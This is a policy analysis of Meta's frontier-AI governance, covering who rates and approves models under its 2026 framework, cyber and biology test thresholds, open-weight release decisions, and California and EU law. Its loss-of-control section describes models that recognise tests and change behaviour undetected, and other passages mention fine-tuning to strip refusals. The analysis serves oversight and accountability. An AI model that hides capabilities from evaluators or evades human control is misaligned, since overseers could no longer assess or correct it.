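The public may learn little from Meta's independent privacy assessments. *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment* (Protti, 2021) announced that Meta had submitted the first one in 2021. The consulting firm Protiviti conducted it and found "meaningful progress" along with gaps and weaknesses, but the public version had whole paragraphs blacked out, according to MLex's *Redacted Facebook privacy assessment leaves information gaps on compliance*. Meta also disputes the FTC's authority over the settlement. Law360's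 *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement* reported that one of Meta's lawyers told a federal judge in Washington that his court has exclusive jurisdiction over it.

### The connection to frontier models

These reviews are separate from the Frontier AI Framework's model assessments, which require experiments on the model. A product team cannot use a questionnaire to determine how much a model would help someone make a pathogen.

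The two processes can still apply to the same launch. If Meta puts a new model into its WhatsApp assistant, that is a product change and needs a product review, whatever the model's assessors have concluded. Meta's April 2026 framework also cites the mandatory launch review as part of its accountability structure. Automation could help with simple checks in that review, such as blocking a launch until the responsible executive has approved the model, but it would be much less suited to judging whether the executive was right.

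The 90% figure refers to product reviews, of which Meta conducts more than a thousand a month, so it is not evidence of how Meta tests frontier models. A handful of major model releases a year would barely affect it. NPR's "AI safety" and Sherman's "AI governance" were subjects within those product reviews. Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the reviews, but has not published the share it has automated.

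## April 2026, the rewritten framework names two owners

On 8 April 2026, fourteen months after the first version, Meta published the second version of its policy on catastrophic risk, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. It gives the main duties to two offices, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, instead of version 1.1's anonymous "leadership team". The framework does not name the people who held these offices, but Alexandr Wang had been Chief AI Officer since June 2025. Meta does not appear to have published a later version by December 2026.

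Meta's announcement, *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), calls the new policy "significantly updated and more rigorous". It doesn't mention either office or that Meta had dropped its instruction to stop developing a model at the critical threshold. The change log on the framework's last page lists both changes.

### The duties and who holds them

The Director runs the risk assessments, puts safeguards in place, and writes the preparedness reports, in which Meta explains to the public how it assessed a model and why it deployed it. The Director also writes the reports on Meta's internal use of its models and updates the framework itself. The Chief AI Officer oversees the whole process, supervises the Director, and must provide enough staff, money and computing power for "state-of-the-art" assessment.

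| Duty | Holder in version 2 |
|---|---|
| Assign a model's risk threshold | Chief AI Officer and Director |
| Run assessments, write reports, update the framework | Director |
| Supervise the process and provide resources | Chief AI Officer |
| Approve deployment | Either officer (section 2.1.3); Chief AI Officer (section 2.3) |
| Confirm a new version of the framework | Chief AI Officer and Director |
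| Review risk practices and check compliance | An internal governance function |
| Oversee product and regulatory compliance | Board of directors |

This is a large improvement on version 1.1, which named no office. Meta also can no longer abolish the post of Director or move it to another division without amending the framework or leaving a false statement in it.

Meta also separated some of the staff who test its models from those who train them. It withholds certain safety tests from the training teams so that they can't tune a model to pass them, deliberately or not. This keeps the trainers from influencing the results, but it wouldn't stop a manager in charge of both groups from doing so.

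Only the last two bodies in the table, the governance function and the board, are outside that chain of command. The governance function "periodically" reviews how Meta manages risk and checks compliance by "product teams". TBD Lab, which builds the language models, is a research unit, so it is unclear whether those checks cover it. The board oversees "product and regulatory compliance", which may not include a voluntary safety policy. Meta did not say that either body sees a model's test results before release or can reverse an approval.

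Meta describes this as a "Lines of Defense" model. In the usual version, the people who run an activity manage its risks, a separate risk department monitors them, and internal auditors check both. Meta didn't say which line the Director belongs to. Someone who reports to the head of the AI division would normally count as one of the people running the activity, not one of those monitoring it.

### Who can approve a model

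The framework contradicts itself on who can approve a model. Under Section 2.1.3, "the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk" makes the final decision to ask for more testing, require more safeguards, or approve the model. Section 2.3, on accountability, makes the Director responsible for carrying out deployments "with the approval of the Chief AI Officer". The Director could therefore approve a model alone under Section 2.1.3, but doing so would violate Section 2.3.

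Section 2.3 probably takes precedence, because it is more detailed and section 2.1.3 refers to it. A sensible way to reconcile the two is that the Director can order further tests or safeguards at any time, but only the Chief AI Officer can give final approval. Some doubt remains because the change log calls both officers "responsible decision-makers".

Suppose a model is ready while Wang is travelling, and the product team wants to launch it the next morning. If either officer's approval is enough, the Director can approve the launch that night. Otherwise the team has to wait for Wang.

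Suppose the Director wants three more weeks of biology tests, but Wang thinks the existing results are good enough. On the "either officer" reading, Wang can approve the model alone. On the other reading, Wang's approval is decisive, and the Director works for him. The model is released either way. The ambiguity affects whether the Director can release a model without Wang, but neither passage lets the Director stop a model that Wang wants to release.

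The Director has more influence earlier, because the two officers assign the risk threshold together. If the Director thinks a model is high-risk and Wang thinks it is moderate, the framework's use of "and" suggests that neither can decide alone. Meta provided no way to resolve such a disagreement. It could have let the higher rating stand until someone outside the division reviewed the evidence, which would have made the joint signature an effective check.

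### Where complaints go

Employees can report a breach of the framework through internal channels, anonymously if they wish. Meta promised to update them on their reports and to protect those who report in good faith from retaliation. In April 2026, Meta was still developing the detailed protocol, though it already had a general whistleblower policy.

All reports "will be ultimately submitted" to the governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director. This makes sense for most complaints. If a tester notices that colleagues evaluated an outdated checkpoint, for example, the Director needs to know quickly and is best placed to fix it.

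It makes much less sense if the complaint is that the Director left a bad result out of a report, or that Wang approved a model before the tests were finished. Meta made no exception for such cases. Anonymity offers limited protection, because perhaps five people know about a given test, and a report detailed enough to act on may reveal which of them wrote it. The governance function also gets the report, so the two officers can't simply suppress it, but the employee still has to accuse a superior in a document the superior will read.

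### From "stop" to "develop with mitigations"

| | Version 1.1, February 2025 | Version 2, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main standard | Would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario | Could "substantially contribute" to one |
| Critical threshold | Stop development | Develop with mitigations |
| High threshold | Do not release | Deploy with mitigations |
| Moderate threshold | Release | Deploy |
| Access to the model | Critical: a small number of experts; high: a core research team | "Heightened access controls" for both |
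| Risks covered | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | The same, plus loss of control |
| Models covered | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Those likely to surpass Meta's own models or the most advanced in a risk area, or trained with at least 10^26 operations |

Much of Meta's apparent shift from two prohibitions to two permissions in the second and third rows is a change in wording, because neither "do not release" nor "stop" was a permanent ban in version 1.1. Under "do not release", version 1.1 also required staff to reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk, and a moderate-risk model could be released. Under "stop", it required them to pause, look for safeguards, and resume once they had identified adequate ones.

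The new text is stricter about when Meta will continue developing a critical model. Safeguards must be "defined, implemented and validated", whereas under version 1.1 Meta only had to have identified them. The new framework also says that the tight security a critical model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development". In practice, development of such a model would still stop for a while.

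The old labels had some value, because an engineer who thought a model had reached the critical threshold could point to the words "stop development". Under version 2, the same engineer has to argue that the safeguards aren't good enough, against colleagues who have spent weeks building them. The summary table of thresholds weakens the rule further. It allows development to proceed if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", while the text below it requires reducing them to moderate.

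The rewritten framework loosens the access rules more clearly. Version 1.1 specified roughly who could use a dangerous model. The new version's "heightened" controls could allow access to a dozen people or a thousand, as long as more had access before.

What "deploy with mitigations" permits depends on which mitigations Meta accepts as sufficient, and Meta gave an example for biology. On BioTIER, a set of questions that includes information useful for making biological weapons, a model above the moderate threshold should refuse or answer safely at least 80% of the time. The minimum drops to 40% when testers use typical tricks to get around the model's safeguards, so a model could answer more than half of those questions unsafely and still meet the example. These minimums are low for a weapons test, though version 1.1 included no numbers at all. Meta called them illustrative, said it might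 raise them for more capable models, and separately required strong evidence that safeguards withstand attack.

The change of standard from "uniquely enable" to "substantially contribute" matters more than any of the labels. Under the old standard, Meta's model could be excluded because a competitor's model was equally capable. Now it needs only to be "a material factor". "Material" is as vague as "uniquely" was, but it covers more models. Meta also dropped the requirement that a model have all of the enabling capabilities before it gets the deeper tests.

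Meta partly fixed the moving baseline as well. Version 1.1 compared the cost of an AI-assisted cyberattack with black market prices, which would fall as criminals adopted AI. Version 2 compares it with what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities". However, the control group in an uplift study still gets "existing AI models". An assessor could therefore find that a model makes an attack far cheaper than it would be without AI but adds almost nothing to what people can already do with existing models. Meta didn't say which finding should take precedence.

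The rewritten framework no longer includes the procedure for lowering a critical rating by adding a new threat scenario. Meta can still remove scenarios that no longer meet its criteria, but both officers must now confirm a revision, and Meta must record it in the change log. The framework commits Meta to including a justification in these entries, but the April 2026 entry lists the changes without explaining why Meta replaced "stop".

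### The cyber screen

For most risks, Meta still relies on experts to judge whether a result is worrying, but it now has a numerical threshold for two of its three cyber outcomes, break-ins and the exploitation of unknown software flaws.

Testers begin with "simple" challenges, which involve a single target with minimal defences, such as one vulnerable computer or a puzzle from a hacking competition. The model gets no guidance. For each category of challenge, testers calculate pass@10, the probability that the model succeeds at least once in ten independent attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category, its cyber risk is moderate or lower and testing can end. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates the risk high and will not go ahead with the planned deployment until harder tests are complete.

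Scoring 75% on this measure is easier than it sounds. If a model has probability *p* of solving a challenge in one attempt, it fails all ten attempts with probability (1 − *p*)^10. So:

pass@10 = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10

Setting this to 0.75 gives (1 − *p*)^10 = 0.25, so 1 − *p* ≈ 0.871 and *p* ≈ 0.129. A model that succeeds in about 13% of attempts would therefore trigger the provisional high rating. The score would be 40% at a success rate of 5% per attempt, 65% at 10%, and 89% at 20%.

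The 13% figure applies when all challenges in the category are equally hard for the model. A model that always solves three quarters of them and never solves the rest also scores 75%, but its average success per attempt is 75%. An average of 13% is the lowest that can trigger the screen, because repeated attempts add little on challenges that a model already solves easily.

A sensitive trigger is right for a first screen. An attacker can easily run a model again, so one success in ten attempts shows a real capability. A false alarm only means some extra testing for Meta, while a miss would be worse. A model with a 12% chance of success per attempt scores 72% over ten attempts, and if it does no better in any other category, its cyber assessment ends there. An attacker who let that model try 50 times would almost certainly succeed. These are simple challenges, so such a miss wouldn't be a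 catastrophe, but which models reach the cutoff depends heavily on the choice of ten attempts.

The harder tests include breaking into several computers across a network with standard defences, and finding and exploiting serious flaws in a large body of real code. A high rating becomes definite if, for example, the model completes at least one difficult corporate-scale network challenge without setting off an alarm. The text is again unclear about how often the model must succeed. Meta wants "reliable and consistent success", but its example uses pass@10 without a percentage, so one success in ten attempts might be enough.

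The provisional rating helps accountability because it holds a deployment automatically. Neither officer has to make an unpopular decision, and an official who released a model during the hold would have broken a clear rule.

### One model under both versions

Suppose Meta trains a model called Rowan for its own assistant and doesn't plan to publish the weights. Rowan succeeds in 15% of attempts in one category of simple challenges, breaking into single machines, and does worse in the other categories.

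Version 1.1's example of a worrying capability was solving complex challenges as well as a professional, and Rowan falls far short of that. The experts might have ordered deeper tests because of how similar models had performed, but they could also have stopped there. Under version 2, Rowan's 15% success rate per attempt gives a pass@10 of about 80%, so the model is provisionally high-risk and its launch is on hold.

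In the harder tests, Rowan takes over an imitation company network twice in ten attempts without setting off an alarm. A competitor's model, already on sale, does equally well. In 2025, the competitor's result would have made Rowan a moderate-risk model, ready for release. Rowan doesn't uniquely enable the attack, because criminals could run it with the other model, and people using Rowan do no better than people using existing AI.

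The 2026 framework compares Rowan with a world that has no frontier AI, and by that comparison Rowan makes the attack much easier. The Chief AI Officer and the Director should therefore rate the risk high. Meta then trains Rowan to refuse such requests, adds filters, and blocks accounts that keep trying. Testers attack these safeguards with the best known methods and rarely get through. The assessors conclude that the residual risk is moderate, so Wang can approve the launch.

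If the assessors of 2025 had somehow rated Rowan high, they would have taken almost the same path, because version 1.1 also told them to reduce the risk to moderate. For Rowan, "deploy with mitigations" hardly differs from "do not release". What differs is that the new standard makes the safeguards compulsory, where the old one would have let Meta launch without them. (For an open-weight release, testers would also have to assume that attackers can retrain the model.)

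The result still depends on the two officers. If they had preferred the uplift study, which allows the control group to use the competitor's model, they could have called Rowan's contribution immaterial. If they wanted to launch on time, they would be more inclined to read it that way.

### Loss of control

Version 1.1 dealt only with people misusing a model. Version 2 adds loss of control, in which humans lose the ability to direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system and cannot feasibly regain it. Meta concentrated on two safeguards whose failure could lead to many of the possible disasters: the ability to evaluate a model before deployment and to monitor it afterwards. It did not try to list the disasters themselves.

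The assessment has two stages. A model advances to the second if it can, for instance, consistently complete software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, or deliberately perform differently on a test when told to. Testers then check whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta, or recognize a test and adapt its behaviour without detection. They also measure how it tends to behave. Meta's examples of acceptable scores are at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on a test of misaligned behaviour by agents. Like the biology figures, these allow many failures, and Meta may revise them.

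One scenario concerns Meta's own organization: AI development speeds up so much that new capabilities appear faster than the company can evaluate them. Meta would count progress as unusually fast if, in several fields, a model reached the top of new benchmarks within six months of their publication, at least twice in 18 months. But whether the evaluators keep up also depends on how many there are and how much computing power they have. The Chief AI Officer controls both, so he would partly be rating his own management.

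### An approver who also builds the models

Wang runs both TBD Lab and the whole AI division. Under the framework, he therefore helps rate the models his own lab builds, decides how much the assessors can spend on testing them, and approves their deployment.

Wang also promotes the models. When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 in September 2026, in a week when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all made major announcements, he called it "very competitive with frontier models", according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). Promoting new models is a legitimate part of a division head's job. But if a late test had gone badly that week, Wang would have been responsible for delaying the model while also having the most to lose from the delay.

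The worry applies even if Wang is honest. Most of the framework's hard questions have no clear answer, such as whether a contribution is "material", whether a safeguard is robust enough, or whether an odd result deserves another week. Someone who wants to launch will tend to resolve such doubts in favour of launching, and will sincerely believe each answer. The Director ought to correct for this, but depends on Wang for budget and probably for promotions, and a run of unwelcome findings could make both harder to get.

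A serious argument for making Wang responsible is that a safety rule is only useful if someone can enforce it, and he can. He can pause a training run, move engineers onto a safeguard, or cancel a launch with one message. A safety executive in another department might make an excellent objection and still not stop the division from going ahead. Wang also knows the models well, and he can't blame another department if something goes wrong, which was too easy under an unnamed leadership team. A catastrophe caused by one of his models would ruin his career, so his interests aren't wholly opposed to safety.

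That last point is weaker than the others. Delaying a release has certain and immediate drawbacks, while a catastrophe is unlikely from any single release and may be hard to trace to one model. People in that position often take the risk, even if they care about the outcome.

The rest of the reply justifies making the head of the division the approver, but not also giving him a vote on the risk rating and authority over the person who runs the tests. Meta could keep Wang's power to stop a model and still have the Director report to someone outside the division, or let a board committee see each rating before a launch. The assessors would still need to work beside the engineers, since they have to test unfinished models and understand how those were trained, but they could do that while reporting to a different boss.

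The Director of Alignment and Risk also lacks the protection against removal that the FTC settlement gives Meta's Chief Privacy Officer for Product, though the Director's office deals with risks that could cause mass casualties. No regulator had imposed a similar rule for frontier models.

### What California requires

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, is the law that bears most directly on Meta's framework. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, and places further duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. Meta's revenue is far higher, so the full law applies to it once it starts training a model of that size.

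California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a framework describing ten subjects, including thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, security and internal use. The ninth is "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes". The section requires nothing else on responsibility, so a company needn't name an officer, separate the approver from the developer, or give anyone independence. Meta named two offices, which is more than the law's wording requires.

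Under the law, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the state's Attorney General can seek. That is a small sum for a company of Meta's size, though a public lawsuit could hurt more. The framework's contradiction about approval could matter in such a lawsuit. If the Director alone approved a model, the Attorney General could cite section 2.3 against Meta, and Meta could cite section 2.1.3 in its defense.

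Once California law requires Meta to follow the framework, doing so is a matter of "regulatory compliance", which Meta says its board oversees. On that reading, the directors are responsible for checking that Wang and the Director follow the rules, even though the framework doesn't say so.

Unlike Meta's framework, California law addresses the risk that a complaint will be shared with the person it accuses. Large developers must give employees who work on severe AI risks a way to report dangers or violations anonymously, with monthly updates on the investigation. The company must share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter, but it doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director whom the report accuses of wrongdoing. The law doesn't forbid the company from doing so, however. It is also uncertain whether the Director of Alignment and Risk legally counts as an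 "officer".

The law also protects these employees if they go to the Attorney General or a federal authority instead, so a tester who distrusts both officers can report outside Meta. Because Meta's framework mentions only internal channels for employees' reports, the tester is most likely to learn of this option from the notice of rights that the law requires employers to provide.

### What the European code asks

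The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply. Meta declined to sign it but must still comply with the Act, and may show that it does by other means. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, gave 2 August 2026 as the date the European Commission could start enforcing the rules. Signatories face less administrative work and have more legal certainty, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University. A company that refuses to sign therefore has a good reason to write a framework that resembles what signatories commit to.

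The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is much more specific about responsibility than California's law. A signatory's framework must describe how the company allocates responsibility for assessing and reducing risk. The chapter's eighth commitment separates oversight, ownership of the risk, support and monitoring, and assurance (independent confirmation that the process works). The head of research or product development may own the risk, but the executive who monitors the process should not also run either.

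Wang would fit the Code's description of a risk owner quite well. The Director doesn't build models but reports to someone who does, and a subordinate of the risk owner probably couldn't serve as the separate monitor. The Code accepts the main argument for a single accountable head but also calls for an independent executive, and Meta adopted only the accountable head.

### Whether the new rules prompted the rewrite

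Meta said in its announcement that it rewrote the framework because more capable models need an approach to safety that "scales with the technology". It did not mention California's law or the European Code there, and the change log lists no outside cause. No source establishes that either the law or the Code led Meta to name the two offices.

The wording nevertheless shows that Meta's drafters knew both texts. Meta's complaints procedure covers any "specific and substantial danger to the public health or safety" from catastrophic risk, a phrase that also appears in California's law. The threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating point operations", which counts later fine-tuning, matches the law's definition of a frontier model. Meta also promised to give "relevant authorities" summaries of its assessments of internal use. California requires these summaries every three months unless the company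 sets another reasonable schedule.

The rewritten framework also clearly borrows from the Code. The Code requires signatories to reassess their framework when they have reasonable grounds to believe that its adequacy or their adherence to it has been "materially undermined", or every twelve months, "whichever is sooner". Meta used the same test and both phrases. It also promised the Director human, financial and computational resources, the kinds that the Code asks companies to give people responsible for managing risk.

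The two sets of rules therefore very likely shaped the document. It is less certain that they led Meta to name the offices. California's law didn't require it, and the Code, which did require a clear allocation of duties, didn't bind Meta. The company also had its own reasons. It was about to deploy Muse Spark, and after the 2025 reorganizations its staff may no longer have known who the old "leadership team" was. Both California's law and Meta's own rules require the company to review the framework again by April 2027.

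## Who decides on releasing model weights, 2024 to 2026

Under the April 2026 framework, Alexandr Wang, as Chief AI Officer, can approve a model for deployment. The framework doesn't specify who makes the separate decision to publish the model's weights or keep them on Meta's servers. Meta changed course on publishing weights more than once between 2024 and 2026. The decision needs particular care because Meta cannot recall weights once people have downloaded them.

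### From Llama to Behemoth

In a 2024 blog post quoted by Fortune (2025), Mark Zuckerberg wrote that "open-source is necessary for a positive AI future". He argued that it would give more people access to AI, keep a few companies from holding all the power, and let society deploy the technology "more evenly and safely". Meta also published the weights of its best models more readily than most of its large competitors.

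Meta still supported open release in February 2025, when it published its Frontier AI Framework. The framework described more than a decade of open sourcing Meta's research and models, and the announcement presented openness as good for both safety and America's position in the world. But the framework also made release depend on a risk rating, which gave Meta a written reason to withhold a model.

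On 30 July 2025, a month after creating Meta Superintelligence Labs, Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence". He still wanted to share the benefits "as broadly as possible", but warned that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. In *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, Bellan (2025) took this as a change in how Meta planned to release models. The Decoder also thought Meta would probably not release its most advanced AI.

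The stated reason was safety, though some of the dangers in the letter have little to do with releasing weights. One was that AI could become "a force focused on replacing large swaths of society", as Fortune quoted it. A company can build AI to replace workers whether or not it releases the model's weights.

Poor internal test results for Behemoth, the very large Llama 4 model, gave Meta another reason to reconsider open releases. Two weeks before the letter, The New York Times reported that Wang and a few other senior members of the new division had discussed setting Behemoth aside and developing a closed model instead. The talks were preliminary, but Meta never released Behemoth. The report is the most direct public evidence that Wang's group could debate the release policy but needed Zuckerberg's approval to change it.

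### Muse Spark and the partial return to openness

On 8 April 2026, the day it published the rewritten framework, Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from Superintelligence Labs, and did not release the weights. Outside companies could use it only if Meta selected them for a "private preview", which Fortune (2026) noted made it even more proprietary than competitors' paid models. Meta said it hoped to open-source future versions, and Zuckerberg promised on Threads that the Muse family would include new open source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta probably would not have said this on launch day if it had concluded that publishing strong models was too dangerous in general.

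Zuckerberg announced the return to open releases on 10 August in an essay, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. That day Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small model that can run on a laptop, and promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 "in coming weeks", according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). The change was partly a response to Chinese competition. Fortune (2026) reported that open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot were getting close to the best American models, and Zuckerberg wanted the United States to lead in open models too.

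In July 2025 he had treated safety as a reason to be selective about releases. Now he wrote that the most dangerous scenario for human control of AI was leading laboratories training powerful models and keeping them for themselves. He told Axios that centralization worried him more than "any of the specific risks others are talking about".

When Meta released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September, it had not decided whether to publish the weights, though it still planned to publish those of version 1.2 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*). In October it kept the more advanced Muse Wonder closed. Wang said Meta generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons (Kitson, 2026, *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open*, citing Bloomberg).

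Kitson contrasted this policy with Zuckerberg's podcast remarks about the danger of competitors keeping their most powerful models secret. The two positions are easier to reconcile if Zuckerberg was talking about access, because a company that offers a model to the public through an app isn't keeping it for itself, even if nobody else has the weights.

### Muse Spark Open

Meta released the version 1.2 weights on 15 October as Muse Spark Open, just over nine weeks after promising them. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion parameters. The model uses 42 billion of these, about 5%, to process each token (a word or part of a word), which makes it much faster to run than its full size suggests.

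The whole model still has to fit in memory. Meta showed it running on two Apple Mac Studio computers with up to 512 gigabytes each. At one byte per parameter, the weights take about 816 gigabytes, so two machines are enough. A person with that equipment can use the model at home, without a hosting company that could notice what they ask it to do.

Muse Spark Open has a more restrictive licence than Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model released under Apache 2.0, which permits almost any use. Muse Spark Open's licence is Meta's own, and its "limited commercial terms" let many developers use the model for free. These terms protect Meta's business more than public safety, because a licence will not deter someone planning an attack.

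| Date | Step | Announced by | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Commitment to open release | Zuckerberg | Safety, access, less concentrated power |
| February 2025 | Open release to continue, subject to risk ratings | Meta, naming no officer | Safety and American competitiveness |
| July 2025 | More care over what to open | Zuckerberg | Safety |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark closed, with open models to follow | Meta and Zuckerberg | Wang's later explanation: security and performance |
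| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer released; Muse Spark 1.2 promised | Zuckerberg | Less concentrated power; competition with China |
| September 2026 | Muse Spark 1.3 weights undecided | Meta | None reported |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open released; Muse Wonder closed | Superintelligence Labs and Wang | Open: wider access and American leadership; closed: security and performance |

None of these announcements identifies who made the decision, but Zuckerberg personally announced the main changes of direction. Wang explained the policy in October, as the head of the division would be expected to do whether or not he had set it.

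The stated reasons don't include cost, though money probably mattered. Zuckerberg plans to charge for some uses of Meta's AI, and other companies can sell access to a model whose weights are public. Seven of them offered Muse Spark Open on the day of its release. Wang's word "performance" is vague enough to include keeping a lead over competitors.

The EU's AI Act is another possible motive. It exempts genuinely open models from some documentation duties, and Kitson connected Meta's decision to this exemption. But the exemption doesn't cover models that pose a systemic risk, as Kitson and Constantin noted, so it may be worth little for a model of this size.

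### The extra tests for open release

Under version 2 of the framework, staff state at the planning stage whether they expect a model's release to be open or closed, because the tests depend on it. For a closed model, testers assume an attacker can send it requests and will try the best known ways to get around its safeguards. If Meta may publish the weights, testers must also consider attackers who change the model's behaviour by training it further.

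Testers must then do some of this training themselves. They may fine-tune any model on relevant tasks or remove its tendency to refuse. If Meta is considering an open release, or plans to let customers fine-tune the model on Meta's servers, it commits to "domain-specific capability training", which means training the model to be better at the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do in an attacker's hands.

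Additional training can greatly change a model's risk rating. Suppose a model succeeds in 8% of its attempts to break into a single poorly defended computer, and does no better in the other categories of simple challenge. Its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.92^10, or about 57%. That is below the 75% at which Meta requires harder tests, so as a closed model it poses at most a moderate cyber risk. The testers then train it on hacking exercises, and its success rate rises to 20%, which raises its chance of at least one success in ten attempts to 89%. The model is now provisionally high-risk for open release, and Meta may not publish the weights until it completes the harder tests. Meta could still use the model in its own products in the meantime, because the framework rates each deployment scenario separately.

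Safeguards widen the difference because the ones that made Rowan, the imaginary model from the previous section, safe enough for Meta's assistant might do little once its weights were public. Its assessors would therefore struggle to argue that an open version posed only a moderate risk. A published model's final risk rating depends almost entirely on its rating before safeguards.

Meta's numerical example for biological weapons is not much help here because it sets no separate minimum for a model retrained to stop refusing requests.

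When Meta changes a model from closed to open, the framework also calls for the company to promptly update the model's preparedness report. This matters because the original report may describe tests designed on the assumption that nobody could retrain the model.

Releasing an older model's weights could still fall outside the framework. The framework covers a model if it is likely to surpass Meta's existing models or the most advanced models in a risk area, or if it is at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found dangerous without safeguards. Meta has often built a better model by the time it releases a model's weights. If it rated the closed version as moderate risk, the open version may meet neither test, even though retraining could make it more dangerous.

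The remaining test is whether Meta used at least 10^26 operations to train the model. A common estimate is six operations per active parameter for each token of training text. Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters, so Meta would have needed about 400 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, roughly ten times as many as it used for Llama 4 Scout. Reinforcement learning and other later training also count, so the model may have reached the threshold anyway. Meta avoided the question by applying the framework regardless.

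### What Meta reported about Muse Spark Open

In the release announcement, Meta wrote that it had evaluated the model under its "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework" and that the model had met the thresholds for release. That name probably refers to the Advanced AI Scaling Framework, but if the framework was also revised, its thresholds might differ from those of April. Meta put detailed results in the model card and promised a full evaluation report "soon". It is unclear whether that report had appeared by December 2026.

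Meta had also given the model extra safety training because of the risks of open weights, and reported "strong safeguards across risk categories measured". It didn't say in the announcement whether it had rated the model as moderate risk before or only after adding safeguards. The extra training was only a precaution if the risk was already moderate, but if the model was high-risk without safeguards, Meta's approval depends on how well that training withstands attempts to undo it.

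Meta released the model with tools for further training. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes support for supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of good answers, and reinforcement learning. Developers have good reasons to want these tools, but someone could also use the same methods to try to remove the model's refusals.

The framework itself is weak on the timing of the full report. Meta must publish a preparedness report "in a timely manner in connection with" a deployment and update it promptly, but it can do both after the release. For a closed model, a late report can still help because an outside expert who finds a mistake can persuade Meta to add a filter or withdraw the model. But if an expert found a mistake in the Muse Spark Open report in November, Meta could not recall the copies of the model that people had downloaded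 in October.

### Permission to publish and the decision to do it

The framework can stop Meta from publishing weights but never requires it to publish them. In a note to the framework's table of risk thresholds, Meta says that final decisions "may also consider additional factors" beyond catastrophic risk. Meta could keep a model closed even if it passed every test, whether to sell access to it or to avoid helping a competitor.

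A closed model is therefore not evidence that a safety officer refused to release its weights. Muse Spark 1.3 might have failed the tests for open release, passed them, or never undergone them because nobody had proposed publishing it. Wang's mention of "security" doesn't show which of these happened, because a company can have general security worries without any test result. Outsiders could tell that the framework had blocked an open release only if they knew that Meta wanted to publish a model and that the model's risk rating prevented it. Meta has not announced such a case.

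An open release therefore requires two decisions. Wang has to approve the deployment under the framework, which treats publishing weights as one kind of deployment, and somebody has to decide to publish. The public record suggests that Zuckerberg ultimately makes the second decision. He can keep an approved model closed without breaking any safety rule, but the framework gives him no power to release a model that Wang has refused to approve.

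### Zuckerberg's votes and an officer's refusal

In practice, Zuckerberg created Wang's job and chose him for it, and the other shareholders combined cannot outvote Zuckerberg. According to Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), his holding companies owned 315.8 million Class B shares on 20 October 2026, which carried about 56.1% of the votes.

Zuckerberg used that majority the same day, when the holding companies approved a new company charter by written consent. Meta told the other shareholders it would not hold a meeting about it. From January 2027, the charter creates a class of non-voting shares, which Meta can issue to raise money or pay employees without diluting the votes of existing shares. This is likely to prolong Zuckerberg's control.

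An officer could still refuse a release. If Wang withheld approval and Zuckerberg ordered the release anyway, Meta would break its own framework, and California could seek a penalty. Wang could also resign and explain why. But the framework would not stop Zuckerberg from replacing Wang with someone who would approve the model. The Director of Alignment and Risk is in an even weaker position, because Wang supervises that office. A refusal would therefore delay a release and make it more embarrassing, but could not permanently prevent it if Zuckerberg was determined to go ahead.

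Zuckerberg acknowledged part of this problem in August. He wrote in his essay that neither he nor anyone else should be the "sole decision-maker" on how superintelligence is deployed. He said Meta was giving its independent board the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and to review whether each release met them. He called Meta a "founder-controlled company", but noted that the chief executives of all the leading AI companies have extensive authority over releases.

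This is a real change from the April framework, in which Wang and the Director themselves confirmed new versions of the rules. If the board must approve the criteria, the two officers can no longer relax them on their own. The board's part in individual releases is less clear. Zuckerberg gave it the power to review them, which might mean a vote before each release or a report months later, and only a vote could prevent harm from published weights.

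The board's independence also has limits. Zuckerberg chairs it and is the controlling stockholder, according to Boardroom Alpha's *Meta Platforms Inc (META) 2026 Annual Meeting*. Shareholders elect the directors, so any who blocked a release could lose their seats at the next annual meeting if he voted against them. Directors still have some power. A special committee of independent directors examined the new share class before it went ahead, and Zuckerberg accepted restrictions on selling his new shares. He might well prefer a compromise to the publicity of removing directors who had called a model unsafe.

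Zuckerberg did not say in the essay which directors would do the reviewing. The board's existing risk and strategy committee seems the natural choice, since Meta (2026) described it in its April proxy statement as overseeing "core strategic business risks". Its members would need information that didn't come only from Wang's staff, and outside auditors could supply some of it. In late September, Zuckerberg said that AI companies had agreed to have their leadership review auditors' reports, according to B.T.'s *Zuckerberg om AI-sikkerhed* (2026). The Danish newspaper's word for leadership, *direktioner*, usually refers to executives, although Zuckerberg may have meant boards of directors.

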